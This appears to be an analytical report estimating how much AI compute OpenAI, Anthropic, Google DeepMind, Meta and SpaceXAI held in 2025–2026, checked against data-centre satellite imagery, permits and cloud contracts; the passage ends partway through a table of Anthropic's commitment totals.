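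For the end of 2025, the main evidence is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Converting this to H100e is harder than for OpenAI because Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium2s. Nvidia chips and TPUs provide similar computing power per watt, so the model treats them as one group with about 977 H100e per megawatt. A megawatt of Trainium2s provides about 754. The model assumes that Trainium2s use 52% of Anthropic's power:

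H100e per MW = 0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861

Small allowances for uncertainty raise this to 865 H100e per MW. Multiplying this by the model's central power estimate of 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the assumed Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. The assumed share is consistent with the roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at Amazon's Project Rainier sites, which the next section examines.

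Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the memo. OpenAI was trying to impress its investors, and a low figure for a competitor would make its own lead look larger, so Epoch AI lets Anthropic's power vary from 1.0 GW to 1.9 GW. 22V Research (2026) used Anthropic's supply deals to reach a higher estimate of 2 GW at the beginning of 2026. That would be about 1.7 million H100e, level with OpenAI. But if the deals describe whole buildings, dividing by the usual ratio of 1.4 leaves 1.43 GW of IT power, almost exactly the memo's figure.

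Anthropic's spending, by contrast, suggests that it had less compute relative to OpenAI than the memo's power figures imply. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could each explain part of the gap.

Later accounts make it possible to test this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, filed in October and updated in November. Sacra, an investment research firm, uses the updated filing in its profile *Anthropic* and reports $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025. If the press figure of $6.8 billion for the full year is right, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter. Sacra's other figures imply about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Averaging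 the two quarters gives a rate at the turn of the year of about $2.9 billion a quarter, or $11.6 billion a year.

At the $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour that large buyers were paying on three-year contracts in August 2025, this spending would rent 830,000 to 1.02 million H100e. To rent 1.19 million, Anthropic would have needed a price of about $1.11 per H100e-hour, which is possible because Trainiums and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia chips. The memo's figure may be somewhat too high, but Anthropic's spending does not suggest that OpenAI understated Anthropic's capacity.

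### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

For a division of a larger company, the calculation starts with the parent's chips and removes those the division cannot use:

usable compute = chips owned × share running × share allocated to the AI division

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes chips take 1.5 to 6 months to go into service, which implies that about 69% of Google's, or 3.42 million H100e, were running.

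The share allocated to DeepMind is much harder to estimate. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025, but it is unclear whether she meant chips, power or money. Some of the cloud half still counts as DeepMind's, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models through Google Cloud. The model assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

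DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Multiplying 3.42 million by 46% gives 1.58 million H100e. Varying DeepMind's share alone, from 32% to 67%, changes the result from 1.1 million to 2.3 million.

Outside evidence on DeepMind's share of Google's compute is inconsistent. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research used about 40% of the total. If Google Cloud used half, only 10% would remain for everything else Google does, including its consumer chatbot, search, advertising and translation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, most of it apparently for shared AI research. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute. Google pays less for compute than OpenAI does, probably under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.8 billion paid for compute,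 DeepMind would have had about 1 million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI thinks that may be too high.

Meta uses many of its accelerators to choose which posts and advertisements people see. It owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 81%, and adds about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity, which brings the lab's total to 996,000 H100e.

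The 52% comes mainly from analysts' guesses. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of Meta's new compute in 2025 to the division, and commentators on a podcast thought recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta has said that most of its capital spending in 2025 would go to its core business, but the division could still have received more than half of the AI spending, because capital spending also pays for things unrelated to AI. If 51% went to the core business and 70% went to AI of all kinds, recommendation systems could have received as little as 21%, which is less than a third of the AI spending, leaving the rest available for the division.

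The estimate for SpaceXAI needs the fewest assumptions because its parent company, SpaceX, has disclosed how many chips its Memphis data centres hold. Those data centres provided at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and rented capacity and smaller sites probably added about 61,000. Epoch AI's model includes a one-in-three chance that part of another batch of 110,000 GPUs was already running, and gives a median of 635,000 H100e. The figure at the dataset's launch was 615,000.

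### The ranking at the end of 2025

| Developer | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

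The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of all the AI compute sold by then. They also suggest that Anthropic's compute grew fastest in 2025, nearly sixfold, moving it from fourth place to third.

Adjacent places in the ranking are often uncertain. A rough way to compare two developers is to treat each interval as an independent log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. This gives the following chances that the first developer in each pair had more compute:

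| Comparison, end of 2025 | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind | 60% |
| OpenAI ahead of Anthropic | 90% |
| Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic | 80% |
| Anthropic ahead of Meta Superintelligence Labs | 70% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs ahead of SpaceXAI | 90% |

OpenAI is therefore only slightly more likely than not to be ahead of DeepMind. For the end of 2024, estimating OpenAI's compute from power puts DeepMind ahead, while estimating it from spending puts OpenAI ahead. Epoch AI is more confident about other parts of the ranking. It thinks Meta Superintelligence Labs was probably not the leader and SpaceXAI was probably fifth, and the intervals support both judgments.

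It also describes Anthropic as "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI, although the two companies' intervals overlap. The stronger wording is reasonable because the intervals leave out some evidence. OpenAI's cloud bill was more than twice Anthropic's, and it had raised about 50% more money by the end of 2025. Some errors would also move both estimates in the same direction. For example, both would fall if Nvidia chips in service provided less computing power per watt than the model assumes.

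### Models sold through a cloud partner

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on whether they include the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to run the two developers' models for cloud customers. These chips earn money for the developer, which is a reason to count them, but the developer may not control them or be able to use them for research.

Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it treats Anthropic and OpenAI differently. Anthropic pays for the computing that cloud companies use to sell its models and records all of those sales as its own revenue, so Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes these chips. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing that Microsoft used to sell its models, and it recorded only its 20% share of the sales, so Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI probably leaves these chips out.

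Estimates of how much compute goes to sales through cloud partners are uncertain. Anthropic reportedly paid its partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. If the partners kept 40% of what customers paid, those sales came to $900 million. If they kept 20%, sales were $1.8 billion, or 40% of Anthropic's revenue that year. Epoch AI assumes roughly $1 billion, near the low end. Because most of Anthropic's computing went to research, Epoch AI concludes that sales through partners used about 10% of the company's total compute. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models may have used up to 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

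In the published figures, OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic, but partner sales were counted differently for the two companies. Leaving them out for both raises the ratio to about 1.6, and including them for both could raise it to 1.8. The case for counting Microsoft's chips weakened in April 2026, when a new agreement ended OpenAI's share of Microsoft's partner sales.

For Google and Meta, the equivalent problem is deciding what counts as frontier AI. DeepMind's research may improve Google's advertising and search systems, and analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to include image and video generators. Epoch AI tries to exclude systems that rank posts and advertisements, but it has no precise definition of frontier work. It considers this a smaller problem than its uncertainty about how Google and Meta divide their chips.

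### Dividing compute between research and customers

Outsiders usually use company accounts to estimate how a developer divides its compute between research and inference. The cost of running models for paying customers normally appears under "cost of revenue", while the cost of experiments and training appears under research and development.

OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. In 2024, a larger share went to research. If its chips were divided in the same proportions as its spending, OpenAI was using about 900,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025.

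Anthropic's prospectus provides newer evidence, but press accounts of it appear to conflict. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure as the company's total for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion and that computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion. Those two costs add up to $12.1 billion, over $3 billion more than EconoTimes' total.

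The $9.7 billion figure almost certainly covers more than compute. R&D World gives $9.74 billion as Anthropic's entire research and development expense for the period, which would include salaries. If all of the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers paid for compute, it made up 27% of the $8.945 billion compute total. That would leave at most $6.5 billion for research compute, so at least $3.2 billion of the research budget would have paid for other things. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, similarly finds that less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers.

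The 27% is still approximate. Cost of revenue can include customer support and payment fees, which would make the true share lower. If Anthropic records the cost of serving free users under another heading, the true share would be higher.

This figure also provides a check on the estimate for DeepMind. At the end of 2025, 27% of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e was about 320,000 H100e for customers. The model assigns DeepMind about 600,000 H100e within Google Cloud, mostly to serve businesses that use Gemini. Yet the investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in AI sales to businesses. Google may need more compute per dollar of sales if its prices are lower. But if its business customers used no more than Anthropic's, DeepMind's total would be about 1.3 million H100e instead of 1.58 million.

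Shares of spending can also differ from shares of chips because some capacity costs more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's updated prospectus, which attributes the loss partly to short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Sacra puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for that quarter at $9.9 billion, so the $5 billion of short-term compute made up about half.

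Suppose the short-term capacity cost twice as much per H100e-hour. The half of the bill spent on it would have bought only about a third of the computing power, and an analyst who converted the whole bill at long-term prices would overestimate Anthropic's compute by 34%. If Anthropic rented this capacity mainly to meet sudden demand from customers, the customers' share of the chips would also be smaller than their share of the bill.

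### Changes during 2026

The December 2025 estimates are nearly a year old, and all five developers have probably grown since then. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, to over 5 million H100e by the end of the year, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. The forecast depends on OpenAI getting most of the new capacity at long-term prices. Developers may pay much more at short notice, as Anthropic did.

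Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in spending. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $28.7 billion, or 57% of OpenAI's planned spending, up from 42% in 2025. The gap in chips may have narrowed less, because so much of Anthropic's spending went on expensive short-term capacity.

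In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's two sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. Google's rental of 110,000 SpaceX GPUs from October would reduce that by roughly another 280,000 H100e, unless new chips replaced them. SpaceXAI's usable compute could therefore fall while the total at its parent, SpaceX, keeps growing.

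The difference between owning and renting may also become less clear for Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds that this infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, should let the company replace short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity. As these sites open, cloud bills will cover less of Anthropic's compute, and analysts will also have to count the chips it leases or buys for itself.

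## Checking the estimates against data centres

If a developer is estimated to use a million H100e, an analyst can check the estimate by looking for data centres with enough power and cooling to run them. Epoch AI tracks 99 large sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

### From cooling equipment to chips

The first step is to find the site. After press reports placed Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana. Free low-resolution images are released often enough to show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires sharper images, at about 30 cm per pixel.

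The analyst then looks for permits. US data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Developers often install enough backup to carry the whole site at peak load, so the generators' total capacity indicates the site's peak power. Developers of the largest AI sites increasingly install much less, so an analyst who relied on generators alone would underestimate those sites' power.

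Cooling equipment provides another estimate, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 MW of cooling per tower, or 210.5 MW in total. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW.

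The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI assumes that the building holds the chips its owner was buying one quarter before it opened. Each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 103 MW of IT power. At roughly 2,060 W per GB200, that is enough for 50,000 GPUs, or 127,000 H100e. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of an Abilene building, from sources that include cooling calculations, chip calculations and direct reports. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

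Where Epoch AI had a reference value, such as one based on a known number of chips, the cooling model's result was 77–118% of it. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI used the reference cases to tune it. Further analysis suggests that 80% of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 500 MW means roughly 360 to 700 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

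### Colossus 1 and 2, phase by phase

SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites are a good test of the method because the company has published chip counts to compare with the images. The table combines the timelines in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026).

| Site and date | Change | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, August 2024 | First chips running | 35 MW | 25,000 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | First 100,000 GPUs complete | 139 MW | 100,000 |
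| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 278 MW | 200,000 |
| Colossus 1, July 2025 | 30,000 Blackwell GPUs added | 340 MW | 276,000 |
| Colossus 1, September 2025 | Some chillers removed | 268 MW | 209,000 |
| Colossus 1, November 2025 | New substation due to start | 340 MW | 276,000 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s added | 490 MW | 556,000 |
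| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 220,000 more GB300s | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

Operating capacity at Colossus 1 fell temporarily, although the chips stayed in place. Images from September 2025 showed that its operator had removed some chillers while still installing cooling towers and a third substation. Epoch AI cut its capacity estimate by about a quarter, then restored it in November. When Anthropic rented the site in May 2026, it described the capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's estimates of 340 MW and 230,000 GPUs.

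The power figures for Colossus 2 start from SpaceX's share prospectus, which describes the first cluster as 110,000 GB200s with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone. Adding the usual 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW. A satellite image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and the gas turbines looked connected by October.

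The evidence for the June 2026 figure is less complete. SpaceX's prospectus described an expansion of at least 220,000 GPUs and over 400 MW, which would bring the site to 946 MW of IT power. The cooling equipment in the images could support about 850 MW and the power equipment about 900 MW. Epoch AI concluded the company had finished the expansion on time, but if cooling was the limit, the site could run only about 1 million H100e.

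Images can also expose an exaggerated claim. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI's imagery showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Exact dates are harder to establish, because new images and filings arrive irregularly. For example, the images show only that the second cluster started running sometime between the January image and the April one.

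### Project Rainier and Anthropic's total

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the main site of Project Rainier, which supplies Anthropic with Trainium2 chips. Its buildings use outside air for cooling and have no large cooling units for an analyst to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) therefore relies on permits, company statements and the number of finished buildings.

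Epoch AI estimated that seven buildings on the campus were running by June 2025, with 300,000 H100e, or about 460,000 chips. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there. By late December, four more buildings had been roofed for over seven months and their generators looked complete, so Epoch AI counted them too. That raised its estimate for the campus to 626 MW and 471,000 H100e, or about 700,000 chips.

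This is about 40% of the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic could use at the end of 2025. The Mississippi site had roughly another 200,000 H100e, and Anthropic was probably its main user. Anthropic therefore had at least 470,000 H100e and probably closer to 670,000. The rest of the estimate, about half a million H100e of Nvidia chips and TPUs, depends on OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's power. The check is also not fully independent, because Epoch AI used Rainier to set its assumption that Trainium2s took 52% of that power.

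Amazon gave a higher total for the project at the time, saying in October 2025 that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Rainier also had a site in Pennsylvania. About 500,000 of the chips were in Indiana, so the other sites must have held the remaining 500,000. Epoch AI's Mississippi estimate accounts for only about 300,000 of those, so Epoch AI either dated some buildings too late or missed around 200,000 chips.

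The discrepancy barely changes the estimate of Anthropic's total. A million Trainium2s would use about 63% of Anthropic's assumed power instead of 52%, which would lower the total by about 3%.

Trackers also differ on when New Carlisle reached a gigawatt. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts it in March 2026, when Epoch AI's figure was 910 MW of IT power. The two are consistent if Cleanview measured whole-building power, since hyperscale data centres usually draw 1.2 times their IT power, or about 1.09 GW in this case. By November the campus had the most IT power of any site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had less power but about a third more computing capacity.

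### The lag between sale and use

Comparing chips sold with chips in data centres requires an estimate of the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI puts the lag at half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter, but has little detailed evidence for this range. Its main reference is CoreWeave, whose installation time fell from about three months to a matter of weeks. CoreWeave is a single company that specialises in this work, and its installation time excludes the earlier assembly of chips into servers. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully running about three months later.

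The effect of the lag depends on how fast sales grow. If total sales to date grow by a factor *G* each year and every chip waits *L* years, then:

share of sold chips that are running = 1 ÷ *G*^*L*

With 2.5-fold growth a year, a lag of half a quarter leaves 89% of all chips running, a lag of one quarter leaves 80%, and a lag of two quarters leaves 63%.

Using one lag for every chip causes a further error. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go into use almost at once. With 2.5-fold annual growth, 40% of the stored chips and all of the rest are running, or 60% overall. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would give 40%, and even the true average lag of eight months gives only 54%. When sales are growing fast, the newest batches are the largest, so the chips in them that go into use immediately make up a large part of the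 running fleet.

Delays that affect the whole industry cause the opposite error. In early 2025, many cloud companies had received GB200 systems but reportedly could not use them for months because the racks overheated. A model that assumed a normal lag would have counted those chips as running. Epoch AI argues that such problems eventually reduce sales, because customers stop buying chips they cannot install. Healthy sales therefore suggest, in retrospect, that there was no serious bottleneck. But customers may stockpile chips to secure supply, so a problem can take time to show up in sales figures.

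### How late data centres open

A building can also open late, and it is hard to tell from outside whether one is finished. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), the site's first two buildings were running by the end of 2025. Permits listed March 2026 for the third and fourth buildings, which looked finished in images from that month. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counted all four as running. Oracle then posted that only 200 MW was operational, enough for two buildings. Epoch AI corrected its estimate, which had been twice the true figure.

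Epoch AI now dates the opening of the third and fourth buildings to late May, although Cleanview cites a press release indicating that they were still offline in June. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. The current estimate of 824 MW assumes that the last two opened by November, based on how long an earlier building took.

Some projects run much later. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) describes several that SemiAnalysis tracked through images and local filings, including a New Jersey campus for Nebius, a specialist AI cloud, and an Oracle campus in New Mexico whose gas pipeline has no permitted route.

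| Project | Announced or permitted date | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, third and fourth buildings | March 2026 | Late May 2026 or later | At least 2 months |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Late 2026 | 2029 | More than 2 years |

Images can reveal a delay before a company admits it. The developer Core Scientific had promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025, but images from October showed several buildings at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, without chillers. SemiAnalysis warned its clients of delays before CoreWeave reported its quarterly results.

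Late projects attract the most attention, so a systematic count is needed to show how common delays are. The research firm Sightline Climate examined 110 projects due to open in 2025. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that 26% were late, and Semafor adds that another 10% quietly changed their target dates. In total, about a third missed their original schedule. It is unclear whether the 26% refers to projects or capacity, since Sightline's own text, as TMIA reproduces it, applies the figure to capacity.

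Sightline expected 30–50% of the about 16 GW of data centre capacity planned for 2026 to open late, partly because only 5 GW was under construction and building typically takes 12 to 18 months. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the same figures to a firm called Currence. Both sets of figures appear to come from the same study, so they are not separate evidence.

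Knuhtsen and colleagues reject this forecast. They say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that North American hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those that developers build to lease. Knuhtsen and colleagues blame counts that take every announcement at face value. One developer, for example, announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of work.

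Sightline and SemiAnalysis can both be right because Sightline compares progress with announced dates, while SemiAnalysis compares it with its own forecasts, which had already placed doubtful projects in 2028 or later. Announcements are a poor guide to capacity. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* cites a database in which 90% of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction. But outsiders cannot easily check SemiAnalysis's record because the firm sells its model and does not publish it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

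SynMax, which also sells satellite analysis, found that about 40% of US AI projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved denied any delays. In June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reported that several projects were ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters, while about 4.5 GW had moved to late 2027. These 2026 figures are all forecasts, so the 2025 count is still the best evidence of how often projects open late.

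### Power and generator orders

Electricity is one of the main causes of delay. In several metropolitan areas a grid connection now takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Many developers therefore generate their own power. Large gas turbines can take seven years to arrive, so Crusoe, which is building the Abilene data centre, bought smaller ones derived from jet engines. It ordered 10 in December 2024 and another 19 six months later, for a total of more than 1 GW.

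On-site power does not guarantee speed or reliability. Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Cleanview argues that New Carlisle reached a gigawatt first because it uses the grid. But Colossus 2, which relies on gas turbines, went from land clearing to about 946 MW in under 16 months, while New Carlisle took 25 months to reach 910 MW. Colossus 2 had a head start because its site already had a building, and SpaceXAI put turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

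Generator orders are better evidence of future capacity than announcements because they cost money. Buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators for its data centres, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The supplier, OnePWR, had ordered the generators about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but took over the orders instead.

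The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, about 7% of the typical $30 billion cost of a gigawatt of whole-building capacity. This suggests why a developer would buy them, since they are cheap compared with the chips that would stand idle without them. If they supply whole buildings, at a ratio of 1.4 between building power and IT power, they could support about 1.2 GW of IT power. With GB200s, that would be about 1.5 million H100e, more than Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025. The figure would be lower if some of the generators are spares.

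Such a purchase does not show where or when the capacity will open. The original order also named a different buyer, so an analyst who saw it in 2024 could not have linked it to Anthropic. Of the 15 GW of compute that Anthropic has contracted, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW to particular sites.

### Users, activity and small sites

Images rarely show who is using a building. Colossus 1 looked much the same in June 2026 as it had in February, although its chips had passed from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. Images can also leave a building's purpose unclear. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed six buildings from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio after an industry expert explained that they did not hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed. The site's projected capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

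It is also difficult to tell how busy the chips are. Thermal cameras can at least distinguish running buildings from idle ones. SemiAnalysis inferred from installed chillers that the first 25 MW of the Nebius campus opened around October 2025. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a later drone survey of what appears to be the same building. Cooling units covered the roof but gave off no heat, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. Even a warm roof would not show whether the chips were training a model, answering requests or working at half capacity.

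Small sites are the largest gap in the data. Many data centres below 100 MW get no press coverage, and together they could hold a large amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its dataset covered 46% of the world's running AI capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That percentage depends on Epoch AI's estimate of total chip sales, so the dataset cannot confirm the world total, though it can be used to test claims about particular sites and owners.

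## Judging how firm a compute contract is

Anthropic had access to about 1.4 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and has since contracted for about 15 GW. Most of the contracted capacity is unfinished, so satellite images cannot confirm it. Outsiders have to judge from documents how much Anthropic will get, and a figure in those documents may be a hope, a legally binding commitment, or something in between.

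### Five stages of firmness

Compute deals fall into five stages, listed here from least to most firm.

| Stage | What the buyer owes | Where it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ambition | Nothing | Investor presentations, interviews | OpenAI's $856 billion of planned spending to 2030 |
| Letter of intent | Usually no payment | Announcements, estimates outside a prospectus's table of obligations | Anthropic's estimated $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028–2031, the nearest case |
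| Signed but cancellable | Rent until the notice period ends | Termination terms in a prospectus | Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX |
| Take-or-pay | A minimum payment, even for unused capacity | The buyer's table of obligations, the seller's backlog | Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon |
| Capacity delivered | Rent for chips in service | The buyer's compute expense, the seller's revenue, satellite images | Anthropic's $9.9 billion of expense in the third quarter of 2026 |

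Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release. Even in a prospectus, many contracts fall between two stages. For example, a buyer may have signed a take-or-pay contract that lapses if the supplier cannot finance its data centre.

Take-or-pay terms also secure the customer's payment more firmly than the delivery of the capacity. The cloud company still has to build, power and hand over each block of chips before it can charge for it. An investor in the cloud company mainly needs to know whether the customer must pay, but someone forecasting AI progress needs to know whether the chips will arrive.

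### Anthropic's cloud minimums and leases

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The firmest large commitments in it are minimum payments to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out these payments with yearly averages.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
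| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract is looser because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

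Leases that have not yet begun total more than these minimums, but they are less certain. Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of them by 30 June, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). They start between 2026 and 2028. Forlini puts the rent on Anthropic's five-year chip leases at $125.2 billion before interest.

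Leases on chips and leases on buildings should be assessed separately. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to most of the chips later, so a signed building lease may not yet have chips to go with it. Some of its power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, long enough for several generations of chips. Those contracts add a great deal to the total commitment but provide no computing power by themselves.

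### The SpaceX agreements

The agreements with SpaceX are the easiest to misread. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for three years, but that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus in June specified that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Anthropic was therefore committed to only about six months of payments, or at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

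The terms had changed by October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under agreements that run into 2029. The rent rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The agreements' fixed periods now end in January and March 2027, after which the 90-day clause applies again.

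If one company gives notice as soon as it can, the first agreement ends in early April and the second at the end of May. Anthropic would then owe SpaceX roughly $16 billion to $25 billion for the months after September 2026, depending on how quickly the rent rises and how it divides between the two agreements. The higher figure is only about a fifth of $120.5 billion.

SpaceX can also use the clause to take its chips back. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Anthropic therefore cannot rely on having these chips after the spring of 2027, however much it is willing to pay.

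### Why the published totals differ

Press reports and commentators gave at least five totals for Anthropic's commitments in the weeks before its share sale. The totals cover different contracts at different dates, and several add minimums to maximums.

| Total | Date | What it covers | Minimum or maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud contracts, including SpaceX | A mixture |
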